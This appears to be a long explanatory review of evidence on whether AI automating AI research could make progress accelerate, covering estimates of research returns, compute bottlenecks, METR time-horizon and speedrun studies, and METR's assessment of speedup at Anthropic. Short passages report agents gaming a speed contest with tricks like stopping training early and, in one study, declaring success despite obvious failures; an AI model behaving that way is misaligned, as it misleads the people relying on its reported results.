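Growth models of AI depend on numbers that can't be taken from the history of technology, most importantly the return to research, r, and how much a fixed stock of chips would hold back automated researchers. Several groups have tried to estimate these from data on AI itself. Their estimates of r fall on both sides of 1, the level above which, in the simplest models, progress keeps accelerating after full automation.

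### The return to research

Research usually gets harder as a field advances. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has taken ever more research effort, according to Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), whom Cunningham and colleagues cite. That makes acceleration unlikely with a fixed number of human researchers. Whether progress would accelerate with automated researchers depends on r for software.

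Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated r in 2024 by comparing the growth of research effort with the growth of efficiency in several areas of software. In computer vision, which had the best data, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times each time the number of researchers doubled. Their results for language models and for reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error, also suggested a good chance that r is above 1, but the wide margins of error included values below 1.

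Research effort is hard to measure. Counting a field's published papers leaves out ideas from other fields, and counting a company's own staff and chips leaves out what it learns from outsiders. Eth and Davidson relied heavily on the 2024 estimates when they concluded that r is probably above 1, so their paper is not independent evidence that r is above 1.

Davidson and Houlden also started from 1.4 and adjusted it for the ways automated AI research would differ from past computer vision research.

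| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training makes models more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
| Models also improve through changes made after pretraining | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get bigger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

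Most of these adjustments are much larger than the gap between 1.2 and 1. To account for the gain in capability, Davidson and Houlden doubled r, a compromise between estimates of 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. If the other adjustments stay the same in proportion, a factor of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and a factor of 2.5 gives 1.5.

The adjustment for experiment compute matters just as much. The paper cuts r by only a quarter, because companies' growing stocks of chips haven't let them run more experiments at the scale of their best models, which have also grown. But elsewhere it gives compute half the weight in research, and cutting r by half at this step would have produced a final value of 0.8.

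Davidson and Houlden consider anything from 0.4 to 3.6 possible, which implies about a 60% chance that progress accelerates after full automation. They then ran many simulations with compute held fixed to see how much progress would occur in a short time.

| Progress at the recent pace | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years | about 20% | about 10% |

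They assume that software has recently produced half of all AI progress, so matching three years of overall progress through software alone requires six years' worth of software improvement. The one-time gain when AI takes over the research could be enough to provide this. In their assumed range, the gain is sixfold or more about 60% of the time, so the first figure in the table depends on it at least as much as on r.

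The evidence for the gain is thin. It includes a survey of five researchers, whose answers implied a tenfold gain when they were asked about the total and a 28-fold gain when they were asked about each source of speed-up separately. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its exact numbers.

Making ten years of progress in one year would also require software to be far from its limits. They assume that training the first fully automated researcher takes about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain uses in a lifetime of learning. Software might become much more efficient than the brain, since a person sees little data and spends much of life on things unrelated to AI research. Taking such possibilities together, they estimate that software could still become between a million and ten quadrillion times more efficient.

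### Whether more researchers can make up for fewer chips

Suppose full automation gives a company 100 times as much research labour but no more compute for experiments. The extra researchers could design experiments more carefully, drop bad ideas sooner and test more ideas on small models. Labour would then substitute for compute, at least in part. But if every important idea needed a large test run, most of the new researchers would be waiting for chips, and labour and compute would be complements.

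Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company changes its ratio of compute to labour when their relative price changes by 1%. The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute doesn't, assuming both start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution | 100 times the labour | 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 times the effort | about 3,200 times |
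| 1 | 10 times | 100 times |
| 0.5 | just under 2 times | 2 times |
| 0 | no increase | no increase |

At any elasticity below 1, adding labour can raise research effort only up to a limit. An elasticity of 0.5 would therefore prevent most of the one-time gain from automation, as well as any lasting acceleration.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if the elasticity is below 1, automation leads to explosive growth only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. They consider this implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have produced an explosion without automation. If the elasticity is above 1, the usual condition that r exceeds 1 applies. Davidson and Houlden assume an elasticity of exactly 1, and their r of 1.2 already allows for fixed compute.

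Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, the companies bought far more of it per employee, as would be expected if compute could easily replace labour. The 27 yearly observations gave an elasticity of 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

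They then assumed that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's best model. Those models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even as compute got cheaper. Under this assumption, the same data gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

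Neither result is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research compute for most companies and years, so they set it at a third of training compute throughout, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumes that the number of full-size experiments stayed constant, but the second calculation depends on how that number changed. The estimate that 90% of OpenAI's R&D compute went to experiments in 2024 implies that research compute was nine times training compute. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

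The version with full-size experiments has weaker data but may be closer to the truth. If raw compute were the right measure, as the first version assumes, accounting for the size of the best models shouldn't have changed the answer, but the answer changed completely.

How much computing power limits AI research depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, a company can run 1,000 of them with the computing power needed for one full-size test. But if the ratio stayed at 1,000, the number of experiments would still be fixed. Automated researchers could keep getting around this limit only by learning to predict from smaller and smaller tests.

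Researchers' guesses suggest that compute is less of a constraint than many fear. Davidson and Houlden report that the *AI 2027* forecasters asked some researchers how they would manage with a tenth of their compute, and they expected to progress 40% more slowly. If compute had half the weight in research, with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, progress would slow by 68%. But these guesses are about laboratories where human labour is still scarce. If labour and compute are complements, compute will matter more once labour is abundant.

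### Algorithms that work best at large scale

Fixed compute could also slow progress by making new algorithms less useful. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Ho, Besiroglu and others, gives a widely used estimate that training efficiency roughly triples each year. The estimate assumes that an improvement helps equally at every scale, because letting the benefit vary with scale hardly improved the fit to historical data.

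In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) investigated experimentally which inventions had produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that the earlier paper estimated for 2012 to 2023. They replaced the components of a small modern language model with older ones and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the inventions they tested made training only 7.9 times as efficient, even including the move from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to the transformers that current models use. Adding published estimates for inventions they hadn't tested brought the total to about 76 times.

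They then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes and found that the transformer's efficiency advantage grew with scale. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Extrapolating to the compute that companies used in 2023, they attributed a 352-fold gain to the transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Everything else contributed a factor of 2.6, for a total gain of about 3,400-fold. Companies would have seen little of this gain if they had kept training small models.

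The study extrapolates far beyond the models it tested, none of which had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network). It also leaves out inventions since 2023, including the training that teaches models to reason at length. Still, it shows that the growth rate of efficiency depends on which model is used for comparison. If developers add the same twofold improvement to ever larger transformers, efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but does not grow relative to ordinary transformers.

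The assumed rate of efficiency growth has a large effect on r. Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by dividing the logarithm of yearly growth in efficiency by the logarithm of yearly growth in research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives an r of 1. The table keeps their figure for effort and varies the one for efficiency.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Basis | r |
|---|---|---|
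| 1.3 times | Gundlach and colleagues, small models | 0.25 |
| 2.1 times | Gundlach and colleagues, largest models | 0.7 |
| 3 times | Cunningham and colleagues' assumption | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | Estimate including improvements after pretraining | 1.1 |
| 10 times | Highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list | 2.1 |

These estimates cover different years and different parts of AI development, and effort didn't always triple, so the table shows only how sensitive r is. The low values would make a software intelligence explosion unlikely.

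Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that such algorithms inflate r but thinks the effect is small. AI companies probably compare each model with the one before it, he argues, and training compute grows only a few-fold between them. He gives an invented example in which a new model uses three times the compute of its predecessor and appears 3.3 times as efficient. At the old scale, the new algorithms would be only 2.5 times as efficient. By the logarithmic method, that correction lowers r by about a quarter. It would hardly matter if r were 2, but it would take Davidson and Houlden's 1.2 below 1. (They had already made a larger cut for fixed hardware, so applying both would partly count the same effect twice.)

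Cunningham and colleagues suggest another reason estimates from past data may be too pessimistic. Companies expected to have more compute each year, so they had good reason to look for algorithms that worked well at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, they would look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories already do. Nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

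AI companies' own figures suggest that algorithms have recently mattered more than the size of training runs. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's record of how well its models predict text after pretraining and wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. Most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) also reports. Some of these models were among the most capable anywhere.

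This is good evidence that AI can improve a lot without ever-larger training runs. It is weaker evidence that AI can do so without more chips, because a company may need an enormous number of experiments to find the algorithms that make a modest training run so effective. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. And 10²⁶ operations is several thousand times the compute at which Gundlach and colleagues estimated the largest gains, so these models can still benefit from algorithms that work only at large scale.

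### How strong the loop is today

Those estimates of r mostly concern a future in which AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues also put numbers into their three-term condition to estimate roughly whether AI's present contribution is enough for self-sustaining acceleration.

They set r at 1. For the response of capability to algorithmic efficiency, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which has risen by about 6.5 points each time training compute grew by a factor of 2.7, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. That leaves the response of research effort to capability:

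1 × response of research effort × 6.5 > 1

The response must exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each additional ECI point must raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. Anthropic would therefore meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues started from February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, a self-assessment that Cunningham and colleagues think is too high. Even if it is accurate, a fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4 ÷ 16, or about 9% per point, which makes the full product about 0.56. For the product to reach 1,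 the engineers would have needed to become nearly twelve times as productive.

The conclusion is sensitive to r. If algorithms have been getting ten times as efficient each year while effort triples, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7% per point, below the 9%. But research also needs compute, so a fourfold gain in engineers' productivity raises research effort less than fourfold. If labour has a third of the weight, roughly its share of model development costs in one cited estimate, the 9% becomes 3%.

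Cunningham and colleagues expect the response to rise. A model has to be fairly good before it is useful in research, so the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points could also hide a recent increase. If nearly all of the fourfold gain came with the last eight points, the current figure would be 17%, already above the threshold.

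Spending data can also help estimate the response. If a company divides its budget efficiently, an input's share of spending shows how much research effort depends on it. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months, so its research probably depends on AI much more than it did at the start of that period.

But the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers may still need to rise a lot. Based on older data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a model one ECI point better is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the old one. To meet the 15% threshold, the share would have to be about half if the true figure is 30%, and all of research spending if it is 15%. No company publishes this share. The calculation leaves out the separate benefit of AI researchers becoming cheaper to run.

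In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the loop would have to be five to ten times as strong as it is now to sustain itself. That is well beyond the roughly twofold shortfall that Cunningham and colleagues calculate, but it is plausible, because giving labour a third of the weight in research, as above, makes the shortfall a little over fivefold.

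Naam accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, and he expects very rapid progress. He argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that AI's contributions bring sharply diminishing returns, and that keeping up the current pace takes exponentially more resources. Better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he may be doing the same.

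His claim that there is no sign of runaway acceleration has to be reconciled with evidence that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best ECI score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. In November 2026, METR also noted a faster trend in Anthropic's models.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that would leave Naam's argument mostly intact. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did in late 2025, but each company's rate of improvement rose only once and was roughly steady before and after. OpenAI's speedup came when it started training models to reason at length, while AI agents were still too weak to help much with research. Anthropic's later speedup may have had the same cause.

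If that is right, the newer data show that progress can double in speed without a strong feedback loop. Naam would find it harder to explain a second increase at either company without a new training method behind it. Even a correct estimate of the loop's strength today would be a poor guide to its strength after full automation, because AI systems that can do only part of the work add much less than ones that can do all of it.

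### Experiments that could settle the compute question

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that settling the debate requires experiments, because existing data are too poor, however carefully economists analyse them. An AI company could randomly assign some research teams more people, others more compute and others both, then compare how much each team improved its algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill, point out that this would be expensive. They suggest giving teams extra AI agents instead of extra people or, more cheaply still, asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

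Asking managers about the effect of doubling labour might not reveal much. With equal weights on labour and compute, twice the labour raises research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, and by 47% if it is 2.58. Few managers could guess accurately enough to distinguish the two. With 100 times the labour, research effort doubles at the lower elasticity and rises 35-fold at the higher one, a difference that even a crude experiment could detect. No company can hire 100 times as many people, but it could give a few teams 100 times as many AI agents, hold their compute for experiments fixed, and see whether their progress levels off.

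## Tests of AI systems on AI research tasks

Experiments on that scale would be expensive, but researchers have already run smaller ones on programming, machine-learning contests and whole research projects.

### Programmers with and without AI

Between February and June 2025, METR asked experienced open-source developers to list tasks they planned to do on their own projects, then randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each one. Tasks took 19% longer when AI tools were allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%).

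That result reflects the tools of early 2025 and has been hard to update. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers from the first trial needed 18% less time with AI, though the interval runs from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers needed 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Some developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed held back tasks for the same reason. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and twenty without. If half of a developer's tasks are like that and the other half take five hours either way, AI cuts the time for one task of each kind from 25 hours to 7. But if the developer submits only the second kind, the trial will show no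 effect. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. Developers who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

METR's interviews suggest that developers got faster between the two trials, but the data can't show by how much. Even a perfect trial of this kind would measure only programming speed, which is one part of AI research.

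### How long a task AI can finish

To measure time horizons, METR times skilled people on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, then fits a curve to an AI's success rate as tasks get longer. The AI's horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the AI's chance of success can still differ between tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The people METR timed were new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon is closer to a day's work by a new contractor than by someone who knows the project.

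By spring 2026, the tasks were too short to measure the best models reliably. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), and METR warned that any result above 16 hours was unreliable. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored at least 16 hours.

In November, METR added much longer tasks to its tests (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that the latest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of the tasks that models can finish doubles every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year.

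The doubling time is more trustworthy than the horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human completion times and found that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, which would put a 40-hour horizon between 17 and 92 hours. A separate test set, *WeirdML Time Horizons*, gives a doubling time of 4.8 months but puts Claude Opus 4.6 at about 38 hours, three times METR's figure. If more skilled people did METR's harder tasks, the human times for those tasks would be too short and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows, but this possible bias remains untested.

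Multiplying the time horizon by a given factor isn't equally hard at every length, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and found that AI systems had little more trouble with 30-minute tasks than with 2-minute ones. Beyond that range, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. By Import AI's figures, the best models went from 4 minutes to 40 between 2023 and 2024, so some of that growth may have been easy to achieve. This can't explain the later growth from 40 minutes to a working week, which was above that range.

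### Research tasks with a fixed goal

Several benchmarks test machine-learning work directly. Each one sets a goal in advance and scores the result automatically.

| Test | Earlier AI result | Later AI result |
|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench: reproduce a paper's results from its code and data | 21.5% (September 2024) | 95.5% (December 2025) |
| MLE-Bench: compete in 75 past machine-learning contests | 16.9% (October 2024) | 64.4% (February 2026) |
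| Anthropic's speed test: make a small model's training code run faster | 2.9 times as fast (May 2025) | 52 times (April 2026) |

A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code in the speed test run four times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original code was, so a 52-fold gain doesn't mean that AI could speed up the training of a leading model nearly as much. On PostTrainBench, where the task is to improve small language models through further training, people were still well ahead in spring 2026. The best AI systems scored between 25% and 28%, while the versions trained by the models' own developers scored 51%.

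Comparisons between AI agents and human experts also depend on how much time each gets. METR's RE-Bench (2024) gives both the same seven research-engineering problems under time limits. The agents did better under short limits, but the experts did better under long ones because they kept finding improvements after the agents had mostly stopped.

Agents can sometimes outperform human researchers even on a longer project. Anthropic gave a team of agents the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week, and the agents closed 97%. The agents worked for a combined 800 hours, perhaps ten times as long as the researchers, and used about $18,000 of compute.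 They designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

### The NanoGPT speed contest

Gains are easy to find in code that nobody has tried hard to improve. The NanoGPT speedrun is a tougher test because people have competed at it since May 2024. Contestants train a small language model to a set level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight chips, and they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

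In July 2026, METR (2026) used the contest to introduce a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI agent and human researchers make equal progress. The agent makes more progress than the researchers on smaller budgets and less on larger ones.

METR first estimated how much human work it takes to make training 1% faster. Two leading contestants said they had spent about 140 hours on six records that together made training 9.8% faster, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR checked this against estimates for the other records and settled on 16 hours, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then had six models try to improve on a record from March 2026, with budgets of around $10,000 each.

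GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, both from 2025, made no real progress, and their apparent gains were random variation in training times. The expenditure horizon was $2,300 for GPT-5.5 and $3,300 for Claude Opus 4.8. By the end of its run, Opus 4.8 had made training about 1.5% faster, whereas $10,000 of human work would have made it about 4% faster at METR's estimated rate.

The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's gain and half of GPT-5.5's. Some of the rest came from tricks such as stopping training as soon as the model first reached the target. The maintainer admired GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, but described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and said they would be less useful for other models.

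The dollar figures are very uncertain. If 1% of progress costs people $1,000 instead of $2,500, Opus 4.8's horizon falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. But cheaper experiments probably wouldn't have raised the final speed much, because the agents' progress had slowed sharply. The study tested agents working alone, so it doesn't measure how much faster a person would be with an agent.

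### Why early gains can mislead

If $1,000 spent on an agent achieves more than $1,000 spent on a person, it seems that a company should just keep paying for agents. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, explain why that may not work. They compare improvements to apples on a tree. A robot picks quickly but reaches only the lower branches, while a person picks slowly but can reach every apple. The share of apples left on the tree is:

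λ · e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ) · e^(−r_H·x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples that AI can reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and AI, and r_H and r_A are how quickly each finds apples per dollar. The first term is the apples on the low branches, which both people and AI can pick, and the second is the apples that only people can reach.

Suppose AI can reach 40 of 100 possible improvements. With spending in thousands of dollars, let r_A be 1 and r_H be 0.1, so that AI searches its part of the tree ten times as fast as people do for the same money.

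| Spending | Found by AI alone | Found by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 25 | 10 |
| $2,000 | 35 | 18 |
| $5,000 | 40 | 39 |
| $10,000 | 40 | 63 |
| $20,000 | 40 | 86 |

After the first $1,000, AI looks more than two and a half times as productive as people. The expenditure horizon is just over $5,000. With another $5,000 at that point, AI would find almost nothing, while people would find 24 more improvements. So an agent that can do a month of a researcher's work can't necessarily do two months' work if the company runs it twice.

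The cheapest plan is to use both AI and people. In this example, the company should spend about $1,800 on AI, which finds 33 improvements, and then switch to people, because after that point they find more per additional dollar. People then find the remaining improvements at the same percentage rate as before. AI moves the project forward permanently but speeds it up only temporarily, so extrapolating from the first $1,800 would greatly overestimate later progress.

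Cunningham and Shetty describe an experiment from early 2026 in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy left an agent to improve his training code for two days. It tried about 700 changes and found around 20 that helped, which together cut training time by about 11%. They contrast these changes with Muon, a new training method that a person devised during the NanoGPT contest. Muon alone cut training time by 21%, and developers of much larger models have since adopted it. Cunningham and Shetty loosely estimate that an agent could replace between about a week and about a month of human work before stalling.

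The model doesn't imply that progress will stall for good, because each new generation of AI can find improvements that earlier ones couldn't. Opus 4.8, for example, found real improvements where Opus 4.1 had found none. If new generations arrive every few months, the separate jumps may look like steady progress. The model also leaves out how AI helps people, and the possibility that a human discovery puts new improvements within AI's reach.

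Cunningham and Shetty also consider what happens if the apples make the robot taller, as improvements to AI would. Suppose a model reaches one metre higher than the last, and the apples it finds there let the next model reach another 1.2 metres. The gains then grow with each generation, and AI can keep improving without human help. If the apples add only 0.6 metres, the next gain is 0.36 metres and the total never exceeds 2.5 metres, much like the growth spurts described earlier. Which case applies depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the reach of current models, which nobody has counted.

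### Choosing the next step

A test by Anthropic comes closer to measuring research judgement. The company searched its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked each for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which was given the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time and Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026, won 64%.

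Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers had made a poor choice, so the 64% doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than they do. At another 127 moments, when the researcher's next step had been strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. At that rate, Mythos Preview would beat researchers overall only if more than two thirds of their decisions were like those in the first group. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence, since both models faced the same moments. It shows that the models are getting better at avoiding mistakes that researchers make, although the judge was also a Claude model and may share their preferences.

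### Open-ended research

Running a research project for days is harder than choosing one step. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers. One paper was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables of data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running the model and a separate budget for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as they would a submission to a leading AI conference.

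They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled almost all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first ideas resembled the ones the human authors had started with, but the agents dropped good ideas after small, weak tests. One planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five. The other tried six approaches, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and spent most of the remaining time on a paper arguing that no solution of that kind existed. Both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

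The agents also got AI reviews of their drafts. Their built-in reviewer found many of the same faults as the human authors and never accepted a draft, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. But one outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents gave its verdict too much weight. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use AI reviewers to train better researchers if the reviewers can recognise good work, which can't be judged from two bad papers.

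This is a small study, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is close. Still, the agents did better at engineering than most of the project's collaborators had predicted, and a second test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same way. The team couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do advanced AI research.

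An earlier study, Trehan and Chopra's *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), had similar results. It used six AI agents to try to produce four machine-learning papers. Three attempts failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth produced a paper that was accepted by an experimental conference for AI-written work. The agents tended to declare success despite obvious failures. The agents in the later study didn't do this, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. In both studies, the agents showed poor judgement about which experiments were worth running.

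In November 2026, even very recent AI models were still weaker on loosely defined tasks than on clearly defined ones. One task in METR's update had AI systems design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The same update found that they could finish a working week's worth of more clearly defined work.

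How much this gap matters depends on how AI research makes progress. Anthropic argues that big new ideas are years apart, and that most advances come from making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much work at the leading companies is open-ended. If Anthropic is right, a few people could choose the problems while AI did nearly everything else, and progress could speed up a great deal before AI could write a good paper on its own.

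## How much AI has sped up AI development so far

If AI can already do most of the engineering in AI research, AI companies should be improving their models faster than they used to. The best outside evidence comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal records with the company's permission in the autumn of 2026. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI is the main reason.

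### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic had invited METR in while preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could turn down individual requests for data, and METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

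Anthropic could also redact anything that wasn't already public. METR discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redactions include estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks, so readers have to take a good deal on trust. The result is more credible because the evaluators don't seem to have been looking for it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

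The main public evidence is Anthropic's record on AECI, its internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared the rate at which scores have risen since October 2025 with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny gives these results:

| Estimate | Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
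| AECI, with models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

A ratio of 1.9 means that Anthropic made nearly two years of progress, at its earlier pace, in a single year. The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in this estimate because it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The assumption matters because a combined index has to put easy and hard tasks on one scale. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than METR's main analysis assumes, recent models have improved more than their scores indicate.

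METR gives two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores showed, which would make the later improvement look too large. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, so comparing them with other companies' models would understate the improvement.

Progress at Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before October 2025. If the company's normal pace was 20% faster than in METR's comparison period, the estimated speedup falls from 1.9 to about 1.6. METR's overall judgement is still around 2 because it also draws on evidence that Anthropic redacted. Readers who have only the public figures can be fairly confident that progress has sped up, but much less confident that it has doubled.

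### Where the extra speed came from

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which would have been the most obvious explanation for the speedup. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup. On the simplest reading, Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help, instead of about 2 times as fast.

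The 80% is a subjective judgement, and METR thinks that other factors played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. One of them could be training models to reason at length, which nostalgebraist suggested as a cause of Anthropic's speedup. Epoch AI compared several ways of fitting progress across the field and found that two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, fit best on three of its four measures. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast.

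Anthropic's employees don't agree on the cause either. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In a post that Brinsa quotes, co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that AI was speeding up the company's research, but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

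AI still mostly helps human researchers. METR found that AI could not yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, although staff described early signs that it soon might. If the estimate that the pace of progress has doubled is right, the doubling came well before full automation of AI R&D.

### Anthropic's threshold

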